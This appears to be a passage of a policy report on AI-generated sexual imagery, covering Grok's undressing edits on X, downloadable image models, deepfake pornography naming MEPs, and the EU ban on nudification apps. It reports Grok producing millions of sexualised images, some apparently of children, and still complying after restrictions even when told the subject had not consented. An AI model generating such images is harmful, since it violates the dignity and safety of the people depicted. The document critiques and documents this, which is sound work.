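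Hotlines that handle child sexual abuse images can act without knowing which model generated them, because the images are illegal however they were made. But software that matches files against known images misses a newly generated image until somebody finds it, and an offender can keep generating more.

#### Grok

xAI, which owned both the Grok chatbot and the social network X, let people use Grok to edit pictures that others had posted on X. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the group did not establish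 how many of the people had consented.

X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026. On January 14, it announced it would stop Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after these changes could still get sexualised pictures from it, in some cases after telling it that the person had not consented.

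#### How the cases compare

| | Downloadable image models | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Almost 35,000 models of particular people and almost 15 million downloads; nobody knows how many images | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, by one estimate |
| Visibility | Outsiders can see published models, but not pictures that people keep private | Many pictures were public on X, and xAI could examine requests on its own service |
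| Speed of correction | A site can delete a model quickly, but users can upload it elsewhere | First restriction after 11 days, a broader one five days later, with gaps remaining |
| Who could be responsible | The user, whoever adapted the model, the site that offered it and perhaps the original developer | The user and xAI |

The figures in the two rows are not comparable because one row counts models and downloads and the other counts images. Researchers could estimate Grok's output largely because so many of the images appeared publicly on X. If users had received them only in private chats, outsiders would have had to rely on xAI's own figures.

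Grok's weights were private throughout, so closed release did not prevent the abuse. xAI had let millions of people easily edit strangers' photographs without adequate safeguards. Because xAI controlled the service, it could then change the feature for everyone at once, which no developer of a published image model could do. How quickly it did so depended on its willingness to act, and other closed developers had shown that a service could refuse such requests from the start.

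Responsibility is also clearer for a closed service. A regulator investigating Grok knew which company to contact. With a downloadable model, the original developer, the person who adapted it, the download site and the user may all be in different countries. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats responsibility for a harmful modification as unsettled.

#### Measuring the harm itself

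Researchers can also look for victims without first identifying the model that made an image. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found deepfake pornography linked to the names of 50 members. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

That total combines several degrees of harm. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were on a live website. Another 22 members had pages under their names that showed a portrait or biography and linked to AI image tools. Many other results were old search entries whose images may have disappeared or never existed. The search could not find images shared privately or posted on sites that did not name the victim.

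Once an image is found, the victim can ask for its removal, but removal can be slow. Shultz and colleagues note that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, but most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. Shultz and colleagues therefore want regulators to act earlier, against the tools and the companies that support them.

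### The EU ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that gives users the first few pictures free and requires only an email address to sign up. The EU's ban on such tools has applied since December 2, 2026, as part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

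The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell, supply or use such systems in the EU, whether the model's weights are public or private.

#### How it applies to open models

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers can comply with the ban if they build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. A general image tool also needs these safeguards if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make banned material. This requirement is easier to meet for a hosted service than for a published model, because users can remove the safeguards from a published model.

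Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, thinks a developer who adapts an open-weight image model to undress people would count as a provider under the ban. He is less sure that merely distributing the original weights would break the law. The Act usually exempts open-source systems, but a marked-up text of the Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke shows that this exemption does not cover banned systems. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, which may soon clarify some of these questions.

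Alexandersson also says that the ban covers private individuals. That seems too broad, because the Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Somebody who makes a fake nude at home may still break other laws. Britain has instead made it a criminal offence to make or supply tools for generating such images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on these offences.

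#### What enforcement can reach

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act. They can fine offenders up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that offer their systems there, but collecting a fine from an anonymous offshore operator may be impossible.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The only one that had apparently gone offline was subject to Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

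One day is too short to judge the ban, but some countries were poorly prepared. Austria had not yet named a responsible authority, according to its Green party, which campaigned for the ban (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI office, which matters because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, was only five months old.

Authorities can pressure the businesses these sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites still used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google Search, Meta and the two main app stores what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. Losing advertising, search traffic or hosting would make a site harder to find and run, even if regulators could not identify its owner.

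At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight family. If the label is accurate and the sites run their own copies, Alibaba cannot switch those copies off. The sites' hosting companies could, though the owners might then move to another host. A person who runs the same model on a home computer doesn't need a hosting company, an app store or an advertiser, so pressure on such companies would have no effect.

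It is also hard to prove that a site breaks the law. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable people who have not consented, and the picture showed nobody real, so the test did not prove that the sites broke the law. Many of the sites asked users to tick a box confirming consent, which does little to stop someone willing to lie.

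Testing with a real person's photograph would not show a violation either if the person had fully consented, and it would harm them if they had not. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators get full access to how the sites process photographs or legally protect tests that use images people have donated for the purpose.
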